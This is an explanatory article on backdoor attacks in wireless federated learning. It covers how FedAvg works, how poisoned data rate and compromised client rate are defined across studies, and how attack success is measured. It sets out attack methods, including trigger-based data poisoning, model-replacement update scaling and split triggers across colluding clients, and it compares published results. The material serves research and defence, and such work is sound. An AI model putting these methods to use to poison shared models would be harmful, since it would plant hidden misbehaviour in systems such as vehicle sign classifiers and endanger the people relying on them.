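# Backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning: how the poisoned data rate and the compromised client rate set attack strength

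## Federated learning over radio links and what a backdoor does

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, which is the change training made to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data too private or too large to collect in one place, such as what people type on their phones. In wireless federated learning, the clients reach the server by radio, and the server may be at a cellular base station.

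The raw data never leaves the device, so the server cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls some of the clients can train them on altered data during ordinary training rounds and plant a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. The backdoor's strength depends heavily on the share of a compromised client's data that the attacker has altered (the poisoned data rate) and the share of all clients that the attacker controls (the compromised client rate).

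### One training round

Suppose 100 cars jointly train a road-sign classifier, each using its own labelled camera images. Let $N$ be the number of clients, here 100, and $G^t$ the shared model at the start of round $t$. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The server selects $m$ of the $N$ clients at random, say 10 of the 100 cars, and broadcasts $G^t$ to them.
2. Each selected client $i$ makes one or more passes over its $n_i$ training examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce its errors on those examples. It ends up with a local model $L_i^t$.
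3. The client sends its update, $\Delta_i^t = L_i^t - G^t$, over the radio link.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by how much data it has:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_i^t$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates enter the average in round $t$. If three cars hold 100, 300 and 600 images, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates would change one parameter by +2, 0 and −1, that parameter changes in the shared model by 0.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.4.

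Many experiments use a simpler version that gives every client the weight $1/m$. In this example, the parameter would then move by about +0.33, in the opposite direction. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights because a client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. It also reports that published attack studies use the name FedAvg for different versions.

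Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, since every selected client starts the round from the same $G^t$.

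### What the radio link adds

Sending updates is the slow part. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and one of their digit-reading networks, small by current standards, has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each update is about 6.7 megabytes, which takes each client about seven seconds to send in every round at 1 megabyte per second. To reduce the number of rounds, they had clients do more training between uploads, which cut it by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step.

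The clients also share a limited radio band. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (Zhu, Das and colleagues, 2025) points out that if each client needs its own slice of time or frequency, the demand for spectrum grows in proportion to the number of clients. This is one reason for the server to select only some clients in each round.

Radio links are also subject to fading, in which the strength of a received signal rises and falls as a client moves and as reflections of the signal interfere with one another. A car in a deep fade may need far longer than the others to upload its update. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, that such a device has to give up local training time to make room for the upload, which makes its local model worse. In the fixed-length rounds that Chen, Zhao and colleagues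 (2026) describe in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, the server leaves out clients that are too slow, and others lose their connection before the averaging. If two of ten selected cars drop out, each of the remaining eight carries a weight of 1/8 under equal weighting, instead of 1/10.

In a digital system, each client sends its update as a separate message, and the server decodes each message before averaging the updates. In over-the-air aggregation, the clients transmit analogue signals at the same time and the radio waves add up at the antenna, so the server receives only a noisy sum.

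### The backdoor

In the car example, an attacker who has taken over a few cars wants the shared classifier to classify any sign with a small yellow square as "speed limit 80". The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit 80" is the target label. On the compromised cars, the attacker adds the square to some of the training images, changes their labels to the target, and leaves the other images unchanged. Local training fits both kinds of example because a network can learn to recognise stop signs and also learn that a yellow square means 80.

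The compromised cars then upload their updates like the other cars. If enough of the backdoor survives the averaging, the server's next broadcast spreads it to cars the attacker has never touched. A sticker on a real stop sign is then enough to make the model misread it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that federated models tend to keep training after deployment. A compromised client that the server passes over in one round will therefore have other chances to be selected.

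A backdoor's trigger can be something already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the example of a car's sign recogniser that classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every unmodified copy of the advertisement then works as a trigger, whereas an attacker tampering with the physical world would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect.

Other poisoning attacks, usually called untargeted or Byzantine attacks in papers on federated learning, make the model less accurate overall. An attacker might scramble labels at random, or send updates that keep training from converging, until the classifier gets a large share of all signs wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the operator can usually detect such damage by monitoring standard performance metrics. A backdoor is harder to detect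 this way. The test images carry no yellow squares, so the classifier labels them as accurately as before, and the operator would have to test for a trigger without knowing what it looks like.

### Measuring a backdoor

Experimenters therefore need at least two measures. Main-task accuracy is the fraction of trigger-free test inputs that the shared model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. In *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoors that several clients plant together, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) restrict the ASR to inputs that do not already belong to the target class.

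Suppose the test set for the road-sign classifier has 1,000 images, of which 100 show "speed limit 80". Main-task accuracy is 94.0% (940 images correct) before the attack and 93.8% (938 correct) after it, a difference that could easily be noise. The experimenter then adds the yellow square to the 900 images of other signs, and the attacked model labels 720 of them "speed limit 80". The attack success rate (ASR) is 720/900, or 80%.

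The ASR is measured on only 900 images because "speed limit 80" is the correct answer for the other 100, with or without a sticker. If the experimenter counted those 100, an accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR close to 10% instead of close to zero. Neither ASR nor main-task accuracy is enough alone. For example, a broken model that answers "speed limit 80" to every image has an ASR of 100% and a main-task accuracy of 10%.

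Both numbers describe the model at one moment. After the attacker stops taking part, honest clients keep sending updates trained on clean data, and the backdoor tends to fade. Its lifespan is the number of rounds it survives from then on. Lian and colleagues count from the last round in which the server averaged in a malicious update, and they ask for the ASR and the main-task accuracy at the same later round. An ASR measured while the attacker is still sending updates shows how well the backdoor works while it is being renewed, not how long it lasts afterward.

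Measuring a backdoor's lifespan also requires a threshold below which the backdoor counts as gone. The review cites an attack called FCBA, which gives 14 compromised clients different combinations of the parts of one trigger. After 120 rounds with only honest updates, its ASR was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 57.8% on GTSRB (German traffic signs). The traffic-sign backdoor therefore counts as present at round 120 if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 60%. Comparing lifespans across studies is harder still, because 12 of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues coded report no measurement over a period of purely honest training. Dao and colleagues include this measurement in their benchmark by continuing training for 300 rounds after the attack ends.

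A single ASR figure can also mislead because the value in the final round may be high or low by chance. When Chen and colleagues re-ran published attacks in simulations with random client selection and uneven devices, attack success became unstable over time and depended much more on the dataset.

### Why honest updates can look suspicious

A compromised client is hard to spot by its odd update, because honest clients have different data and so send odd updates too. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same source. For federated learning, McMahan and colleagues took this to mean that training examples are assigned to clients uniformly at random, so that each client's data is on average a fair sample of the whole. Otherwise the data is non-IID, and a client's error on its own examples may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error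 over all clients' examples.

Real clients are almost always in this position. A car driven mostly on mountain roads collects many images of falling-rocks signs and hardly any of tram-crossing signs. If the shared model it receives does badly on falling-rocks signs, most of the car's local errors involve that sign, and its training mainly moves the parameters towards recognising it. The resulting update can lie far from the average of the other cars' updates. A compromised car's update may also lean towards one class, because its altered images all push the model towards "speed limit 80". The server cannot tell the two apart by their distance from the average, so if it discards outliers, it may lose the update from the only car that has many examples of falling-rocks signs.

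Small local datasets add to the spread among clients' models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models tend to overfit the peculiarities of their few examples, and that honest clients' parameters differ substantially even though their average makes an accurate model. Wan and colleagues note that detection becomes less effective when differences in data produce the same kind of deviation as an attack.

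The experimenter chooses how much the clients' data differ, and this choice affects the results. Some datasets have natural divisions. For example, Dao and colleagues split FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, by writer into 3,550 clients. For other datasets, researchers divide the classes unevenly by drawing each client's shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes the division more uneven. Dao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, but they found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in earlier attack papers. An update that stands out in one of these simulations might not stand out in another.

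### Attacks on deployed systems

Nearly everything known about these backdoors comes from simulation. In December 2023, Wan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widely reported backdoor attacks specifically on wireless federated learning through data or model poisoning, although researchers had begun to publish designs for them. A limited search of news reports and later research found no documented case since. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on the main task, so an operator could have one without knowing it. A company that found one might also not disclose it.

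The lack of reports is more likely because the attack is hard to carry out in practice than because defences are strong. The attacker has to break into many devices and then wait for the server to select them. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that several attacks lost their effect, or visibly damaged ordinary accuracy, under more realistic conditions, and concluded that idealised experiments often overstate the risk. They also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, from companies and universities, and could list a specific protection against poisoned updates for only three. Most rely on plain averaging.

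Still, criminals do gain control of large numbers of devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes*, Google found that the manufacturer Videostrong had built hidden access into its products and sold it to criminals for uses such as advertising fraud. This was a backdoor in the older sense of a concealed way into a device's software, not a behaviour learned by a model. But if such a device took part in federated learning, anyone with that kind of control over it could also alter its training data.

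## What the attacker controls and how the two rates are defined

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Backdoor attackers in federated learning have much the same goal in every paper, which is a high ASR with no visible loss of main-task accuracy. After training, the attacker needs no special access. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) assumes that the attacker can then only present inputs to the model, for example by wearing sunglasses in front of a camera.

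Papers differ widely in what the attacker knows and can do during training. They also define the two rates differently, so "10% poisoned" or "10% malicious" can describe attacks of very different strength.

### Three levels of access

The weakest attacker can change only a client's training data. On one of the cars, this might be malware that can write to the folder of camera images but can't change the training program. The program trains on the images in that folder and sends the resulting update unchanged. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, define data poisoning as an attack with this limit. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, call it a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule, its defences or the state of the other clients. They consider it the more realistic threat because it requires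 so little knowledge.

An attacker with full control of the device can alter its local data, and can also control the training procedure and its settings and modify the finished update before the device sends it (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023, *FedGrad*). Controlling the training or modifying the update is called model poisoning. It allows the attacker to train longer on the poisoned images than an honest client would, or to make the update look more like honest ones.

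The attacker can also enlarge the update. Under equal weighting, if one of ten cars sends an update of +1 for some parameter, it raises that parameter in the shared model by only 0.1. If the attacker multiplies the update by 10 first, the parameter rises by the full 1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack in 2018 as model replacement, and Lin and colleagues set out the calculation. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and $m$ the number of clients in the round. Instead of its real local model, the compromised client submits

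$$m\,(X - G^t) + G^t$$

Late in training, honest clients change the model very little, so the other $m-1$ local models are all close to $G^t$. The average of all $m$ models is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[m\,(X - G^t) + G^t + (m-1)\,G^t\Big] = X$$

A single client has replaced the shared model in one round. To choose the right multiplier for its update, the attacker must know or guess how many clients are taking part or, if the server weights clients by their data, the total amount of data in the round. For the weighted case, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the multiplier as that total divided by both the client's own amount of data and the server's learning rate, which scales the averaged update.

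The highest level of access is interference with the averaging itself, which the literature describes less clearly. Wan and colleagues treat it as a separate category but describe it in two ways. In their overview, the attacker controls the aggregation algorithm and manipulates the weights of the poisoned updates. In their detailed account, the attacker scales up the malicious model before uploading it, which is model replacement again. Multiplying an update by 10 has the same effect on the average whether the client or the server does it, but scaling an upload takes one compromised device, whereas changing the server's weights takes a break-in at the server. An attacker who has broken into the server can overwrite the shared model without compromising any clients, so the compromised client rate is informative only if the attacker doesn't control the server.

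A paper's label for its attack doesn't always show how much access it assumes the attacker has. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes its case study as data poisoning, but also gives the attacker control over local training in every round. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), by contrast, explicitly bases the choice among three attack strategies on the attacker's access.

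### Usual assumptions

Nguyen et al., Lin et al., Hu et al. and Herath et al. all assume that the attacker can't interfere with the server or with honest clients. Herath et al. also assume that a malicious client has to return an update of the correct shape and can't touch the server's test data.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. In the threat model of Hu and colleagues, the attacker knows the aggregation rule but can't see honest clients' data. Sun and colleagues go further and let the attacker know the server's size limit on updates, to see what a strong adversary could do. They also give the attacker a sample of data from the true distribution, but note that such a sample may be harder to get in practice. None of these models covers eavesdropping, which a shared radio channel makes possible.

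Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labeled examples of the images the attacker targets, which earlier work had assumed they did not have. In their example, the attacker wants the model to classify certain green cars as birds, while honest clients may train on pictures of those cars with the correct label. This training works directly against the backdoor. The change matters less for an artificial trigger such as the yellow square on a road sign, because honest clients are unlikely to have any examples of it.

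Most papers let compromised clients collude. In the model of Lin and colleagues, these clients share their states and updates. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers in the same round divide the scaled update evenly among themselves. Lian and colleagues point out that some forms of collusion are hard to carry out. Attackers can agree before training which part of the trigger each will use. But to exchange information in every round, they need a side channel and must take part at the same time, which is hard to arrange when the server chooses the participants.

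Finally, many papers cap the number of attackers, but in different ways. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker controls less than 50% of the clients. Hu and colleagues assume that honest clients are the majority of those selected in each round. Suppose the attacker controls 40 of the 100 cars, and the server happens to select ten cars for a round, including six of the attacker's. Hu and colleagues' assumption then fails, even though Lin and colleagues' still holds.

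### The poisoned data rate

The poisoned data rate (PDR) describes the data on one compromised client. Wan and colleagues introduce it as the fraction of training data that the attacker controls, and give this formula for client $i$ in round $t$:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{|D_{Ai}^t|}{|D_i^t|}$$

Here $D_{Ai}^t$ is the client's malicious dataset, $D_i^t$ is its benign dataset, and the bars mean the number of examples. The ratio of malicious to benign examples isn't generally the fraction of the client's whole dataset that is malicious.

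The traffic-sign experiment of Herath and colleagues shows the difference. Each client has 500 images, and each malicious client has 100 falsely labeled images of stop signs with a small blue cap edited in above the sign. If these 100 images are added to 500 clean ones, the formula gives 100/500 = 0.20, but the poisoned images make up only 100/600, or about 0.167, of the client's training data.

Now suppose the attacker alters 100 of the original 500 images and keeps no clean copies. The poisoned share is 100/500 = 0.20. The formula gives either 0.20 or 0.25, depending on whether "benign dataset" means the 500 images the client had before the attack or the 400 that are still clean. Herath and colleagues don't say whether the triggered images are part of the 500 or added to them, so their PDR could be 0.20 or 0.167.

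Nguyen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the client's entire training set after poisoning:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{poisoned examples}}{\text{poisoned examples} + \text{clean examples}}$$

Below, PDR means the poisoned share of all the data the client trains on, which is always between 0 and 1. The other formula divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, so a client with 300 poisoned and 100 clean images would have a "rate" of 3. If that ratio is $r$, the share is $r/(1+r)$. The difference is negligible at low values (0.05 becomes 0.048) but large at high ones (0.5 becomes 0.33, and 1 becomes 0.5).

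Even a clearly defined PDR doesn't fully describe the poisoned data's influence on local training, because an attacker who controls the training objective can give the poisoned examples more or less weight than their share of the data.

### The compromised client rate and the round share

The compromised client rate (CCR) describes the whole system. Wan and colleagues list it among their evaluation metrics, but the section in which they explain the metrics has no equation for it, and the settings for their own attack comparison simply give values from 0.1 to 0.5 for 100 participants. Nguyen and colleagues do give an equation, under the name "compromising ratio". If $C$ is the set of compromised clients and $N$ the total number of clients, then

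$$\text{CCR} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

An attacker who controls 5 of the 100 cars has a CCR of 5%. As with poisoned data, the rate depends on whether the attacker takes over existing clients or adds new ones. Lian and colleagues mention Sybil identities, which are fake clients that one attacker registers. Adding 10 fake cars to 100 honest ones gives a CCR of 10/110, or 9.1%, because the fake cars also count toward the total.

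The work needed to reach a given CCR also depends on the number of clients. Sun and colleagues note that a realistic system for mobile devices might have 10 million clients or more, of which the server selects 100 to 1,000 per round. With 10 million clients, a CCR of 1% would require compromising 100,000 devices. In Herath and colleagues' experiments, which use eight clients, compromising two gives a CCR of 25%.

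The CCR stays the same as long as the attacker neither gains nor loses clients, but the round share can change with every selection. If the server selects $m$ clients in round $t$ and $c_t$ of them are compromised, the round share is $c_t/m$. For example, if 5 of 100 cars are compromised and the server selects 10 per round, the round share may be 0% in one round and 20% in the next. The count $c_t$ can be anything from 0 to the smaller of $|C|$ and $m$. When the server selects clients at random without replacement, $c_t$ follows the hypergeometric distribution.

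Wan and colleagues call the round share the "trigger rate", although it has nothing to do with the trigger pattern. They define it as "the percentage of compromised clients selected in each training round", which could mean either the percentage of selected clients that are compromised or the percentage of compromised clients that are selected. If the attacker controls 20 cars and three of them are among the ten selected, the first reading gives 30% and the second gives 15%. The first reading is more likely, because Wan and colleagues expect a higher trigger rate to make the attack more severe, and the effect on the average depends on the attackers' share of the round.

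The names in use, and what each of them divides by, are as follows.

| Name | Used by | Counts | Divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data rate | Wan and colleagues | Poisoned examples on one client | The client's benign examples |
| Poisoned data rate | Nguyen and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Poisoned examples on one client | All examples the client trains on |
| Compromising ratio | Nguyen and colleagues | Compromised clients | All clients |
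| Proportion of compromised clients | Lin and colleagues | Compromised clients | All clients |
| Fraction of adversaries | Sun and colleagues | Compromised clients | All clients |
| Malicious client ratio | Herath and colleagues | Compromised clients | All clients, every one of which takes part in each round |
| Trigger rate | Wan and colleagues | Compromised clients in one round | Probably all clients selected in that round |
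| No name, only $c$ and $k$ | Hu and colleagues | Compromised clients in one round ($c$) | All clients selected in that round ($k$) |

Some names don't specify the denominator. Hao and colleagues list the poison "ratio" among the factors they varied, a name that could mean a share of one client's data or a share of the data in the whole system. If 5 of 100 cars are compromised and all cars hold the same amount of data, a PDR of 20% means that only 1% of all the data is poisoned. Careful reading doesn't always resolve such questions, because some papers contradict themselves. Lian and colleagues found that several of the 19 attack studies they reviewed were internally inconsistent about poisoning ratios or numbers of clients.

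The round share counts every client equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the average. In the earlier example of three cars with 100, 300 and 600 images, an attacker who controls the third car has a round share of one third but 60% of the weight. This weight is the effective share, which also depends on whose uploads reach the server and, in over-the-air aggregation, on signal power.

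### Fixed pool or fixed presence

Experimenters choose how compromised clients enter a round, and this choice can matter more than the percentage of compromised clients they report. With a fixed pool, the attacker controls the same clients throughout training, and they act only when the server selects them. With fixed presence, the experimenter places a set number of attackers in every round, or in every tenth round.

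Suppose the attacker controls 4 of the 100 cars and the server selects ten cars per round for 100 rounds, receiving 1,000 updates in total. With a fixed pool and random selection, the average round includes 0.4 compromised cars, so about 40 of the updates (4%) are malicious. If the experimenter instead places all four compromised cars in every round, 400 updates (40%) are malicious. A paper could accurately report a CCR of 4% in both cases, even though the shared model receives ten times as many malicious updates in the second. The attacker would need to control 40 cars to average four compromised cars per round under random selection.

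In the original distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each compromised client trains on one piece of the trigger. Lian and colleagues report that its image experiments use fixed presence, forcing all attackers into every round of a multi-round attack, whereas most later studies select clients at random. In the later SATA attack, for example, the attacker controls 5 of 50 clients and the server selects 10 at random, which gives one malicious update per round on average. Lian and colleagues conclude that a model's exposure depends on the malicious updates that actually arrive, but found that most studies report only how many clients the attacker controls. The study of FCBA, the attack with 14 compromised clients, reports that the server selects 10 of 100 clients but not how many of those 10 are compromised.

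*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tests both versions under the names "persistent" and "random". It justifies the persistent version by assuming that the attacker has compromised enough clients to guarantee selection in every attack round. Taken literally, this requires at least 91 of the 100 cars, because the server could select ten honest cars if that many remained. Near-certainty requires far fewer cars, but still much more than a small percentage of them. According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), an attacker in a real system would rarely be selected for many consecutive rounds. Wan and colleagues likewise call the high round shares in data-poisoning studies unrealistic for wireless systems with many clients.

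Fixed schedules are defensible if the experimenter derives them from the CCR. Random selection adds noise, since one run may include many more attackers than another. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) gives this as a reason for letting attackers appear at a fixed frequency, which also makes methods easier to compare. A fixed schedule approximates random selection only if the attacker controls a small fraction of the clients and no round has more than one compromised client.

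Sun and colleagues matched the two designs explicitly. They placed one attacker in every $f$-th round, with

$$f = \frac{1}{\text{CCR} \times m}$$

With $m = 30$ clients per round, a CCR of 3.3% corresponds to one attacker in every round, and 0.33% to one in every tenth round. In Sun and colleagues' dataset of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, these rates mean about 112 and 11 compromised clients. The backdoor behaved similarly under random selection and under the matching schedule, which was slightly more effective. This is good evidence that a matching schedule can stand in for random selection, at least for the scaled updates they used. It may not do so for attacks that need several attackers in the same round. Lian and colleagues report that Dao and colleagues, in their benchmark, attribute the weakness of DBA under random selection to attackers no longer taking part in the same round.

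The same formula can be used to check an attack schedule in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). In one experiment, a single compromised client out of 200 takes part in every tenth round during the first 200 rounds. This corresponds to a CCR of 0.5% only if the server selects 20 clients per round. If it selected ten, random selection would pick that client about once in 20 rounds, so the schedule would give the attacker twice as many updates as random selection would. In the paper's fixed-pool experiment, the backdoor became more effective as the share of attackers grew.

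The more realistic setting in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* fixes the number of attack rounds but randomizes their timing. For CIFAR-10, the attacker takes part in 100 randomly chosen rounds of the first 500, or one in five. Each round has ten clients, so the attacker sends only 100 of the 5,000 updates in that period, or 2%. By the formula of Sun and colleagues, this matches a CCR of 2%.

Lian and colleagues propose that researchers report an attacker's budget instead of a single percentage. This budget consists of the number of compromised clients, the number of malicious updates they submit, the number of poisoned examples behind those updates, the total weight of the updates in the averages, and the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples. In the example above, the attacker compromises four cars under both designs but submits about 40 malicious updates with a fixed pool and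 400 with fixed presence.

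## The poisoned data rate: what one compromised client learns

A higher poisoned data rate (PDR) makes a compromised client's local model learn the backdoor more thoroughly, but past some point it also makes the model worse at its ordinary task and its update easier to detect. That point depends partly on how the attacker alters the poisoned examples.

### What the attacker changes in the data

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of images but not the images themselves. On a compromised car, this could mean relabelling every falling-rocks sign as "speed limit 80". Wan and colleagues write that the attacker needs no knowledge of how the client's data is distributed, while Hao and colleagues write that the attack relies heavily on that distribution. Both claims can be true, because an attacker can flip labels without studying the data, but can't relabel falling-rocks signs if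 the car has no images of them.

Label flipping reduces main-task accuracy because the flipped images are ordinary inputs. If falling-rocks signs make up 10% of the test set and the attack works on all of them, accuracy falls by up to 10 points. The attacker can avoid most of this loss by relabelling only images that rarely occur, which is called an edge-case attack. The standard example on CIFAR-10 uses photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck".

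With a fixed trigger, such as the yellow square, the attacker changes the image's pixels as well as its label. Stop signs without the trigger keep their correct label, so in principle the attack does not reduce main-task accuracy.

With a split trigger, as in DBA, the attacker shows the finished model all the pieces together. The main drawback is the number of compromised clients needed, which *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compares across published attacks. DBA needs one client for each of the $m$ pieces. FCBA uses every combination of pieces except the empty set and the full trigger, so it needs $2^m - 2$ clients. Four pieces require 14 clients and nine require 510, which is impossible in a system of 100 clients. *SADBA* instead spreads the combinations over however many clients the attacker has.

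Semantic triggers are changes that could plausibly occur in the scene, such as black sunglasses on a face. Herath and colleagues added theirs with an image-editing model that follows written instructions, then manually removed images with visible flaws. In one of their two tasks, the model classifies hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each of the two malicious clients had a local dataset of 1,000 images, including 300 faces with added sunglasses, all labelled "black hair". In the other task, a blue cap above a stop sign makes the model classify the sign as a different one. A semantic trigger is easy to use in the physical world, but honest clients may well hold correctly labelled examples of it, as with the green cars of Sun and colleagues.

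All these attacks use false labels. Hao and colleagues instead keep the true labels and add a faint pattern across the whole image, changing each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. They train a separate pattern for each class, using the nearly finished shared model, so that the pattern carries features of that class. The compromised clients add each pattern to images of the same class. Hao and colleagues describe these clients as replacing their samples with triggered ones, which amounts to a PDR of 1, but argue that the effect on accuracy is minimal because no label is wrong.

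### What the attacks cost in accuracy

The table compares main-task accuracy under attack with a comparison run from the same study. All the results use averaging without a defence.

| Change to the data | Dataset | CCR | Accuracy, comparison run | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 92.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% | Wan and colleagues |
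| Split trigger | Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 92.9% | 75.6% | 57.1% | Wan and colleagues |
| Flipped labels on rare images | CIFAR-10 | 25% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 71.4% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Fixed trigger | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 92.6% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Fixed trigger, update multiplied by 20 | CIFAR-10 | 25% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 79.7% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Split trigger, update multiplied by 20 | CIFAR-10 | 25% | 72.0% | 43.5% | 69.3% | Nguyen and colleagues |
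| Sunglasses | CelebA | 25% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 77.2% | Herath and colleagues |
| Blue cap on stop signs | GTSRB | 25% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 96.6% | Herath and colleagues |

The studies use different comparison runs. Wan and colleagues trained without an attack. For Nguyen and colleagues, the table uses runs with their own defence, FedGrad, which removes nearly all the malicious updates. Herath and colleagues trained with only the six honest clients, so their comparison model also lacks the clean data that the two malicious clients hold. This missing data can make an attack look harmless or even helpful. With a different network on CelebA, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% under attack.

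The accuracy losses that Wan and colleagues report are surprisingly large. Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing fall into ten equally common classes, so getting one class entirely wrong, with no other damage, would lower accuracy by at most 10 points. Their label-flipping attack lowered accuracy by 28 points, which means it damaged other classes too. They don't report the PDR, so we can't tell whether a very high one was responsible.

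The two attacks with a multiplier of 20 are easier to compare, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same PDR (6 in 25, or 0.24) and the same CCR for both. The split trigger did worse on both measures. This is evidence, from a single setting, against the view of Wan and colleagues and Hao and colleagues that splitting a trigger makes the attack more successful. The multiplier probably caused much of the drop in accuracy, since the fixed trigger without it did not visibly reduce accuracy even at a higher CCR. Neither attack reduced accuracy on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits. Feng and colleagues, who also scale up their updates, found that accuracy dips when the backdoor enters the model and recovers over later rounds.

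### A poisoned example in local training

To see why a few poisoned examples can be enough, consider what one of them does to the local model. A classifier gives each class $r$ a score and converts the scores into probabilities $p_r$ that add up to 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p_j$ for an example with label $j$. The slope of this loss with respect to the score $s_r$ is

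$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_r} = p_r - y_r$$

where $y_r$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Training moves against the slope. It therefore pushes the score of the labelled class up with strength $1 - p_j$ and pushes every other score down with strength $p_r$. Nguyen and colleagues derive the corresponding result for the weights of the network's last layer.

Suppose the shared model is already good and gives a clean stop sign a probability of 0.97 for "stop". Training on that image pushes the "stop" score up with a strength of only 0.03. Now the attacker adds a yellow square to a stop sign and changes the label to "speed limit 80", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01. Training on this image pushes the "80" score up with a strength of 0.99, which is 33 times as strong. Ten poisoned images among 490 clean ones therefore start with a combined push of 9.9, compared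 with 14.7 for the clean images.

At first, the poisoned images also make the model more likely to classify plain stop signs as "80", because the two kinds of image look almost identical. This increases the errors on clean stop signs, so training on them counteracts the shift. The network can reduce the errors on both kinds of image by relying on the square, the only consistent difference between them. Clean examples on the compromised client therefore help tie the backdoor to the trigger, as well as preserving main-task accuracy.

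The push from each poisoned image shrinks as the model learns. Once the model assigns "80" a probability of 0.99 on triggered images, its strength has fallen to 0.01, and further poisoned images change the model very little.

### Weighting the two goals

Wan and colleagues write the compromised client's objective as a mixture of two losses, which the client tries to make as small as possible:

$$\alpha\, F_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)\, F_{\text{poisoned}}$$

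$F_{\text{clean}}$ is the local model's loss on the client's clean data, and $F_{\text{poisoned}}$ is its loss on the poisoned data. The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the client trains like an honest one, and at $\alpha = 0$ it trains only on the poisoned data.

An attacker who can change only the data can't choose $\alpha$ separately. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so clean and poisoned examples count in proportion to their numbers. If both losses in the mixture are averages, this means

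$$\alpha = 1 - \text{PDR}$$

With 100 poisoned images out of 500, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.8. An attacker who controls the training program can set $\alpha$ to any value, whatever the PDR. One poisoned example then counts as much as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)/\text{PDR}}{\alpha/(1-\text{PDR})}$$

clean examples. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 49 when the PDR is 0.02 and 4 when it is 0.2. When the PDR is 0.8 it is only 1/4, so the same $\alpha$ now protects main-task accuracy.

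Herath and colleagues' objective averages the loss within each of three groups of images (clean, triggered, and matched pairs of the two) and then adds the averages. In a training batch that contains all three groups, triggered images account for half of the classification loss, although they make up only about a fifth to a third of the client's data. Further terms make the trigger more distinct to the network and keep the update close to the shared model. When the server used plain averaging to combine client updates, the objective gained little over ordinary training on the mixed data. ASR rose from 77.2% to 81.3% and from 91.6% to 91.7% with two networks on CelebA, and from 96.6% to 100% on traffic signs, but several of these figures had standard deviations of about 5 or 6 points. An epoch took malicious clients 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as honest ones on the same hardware.

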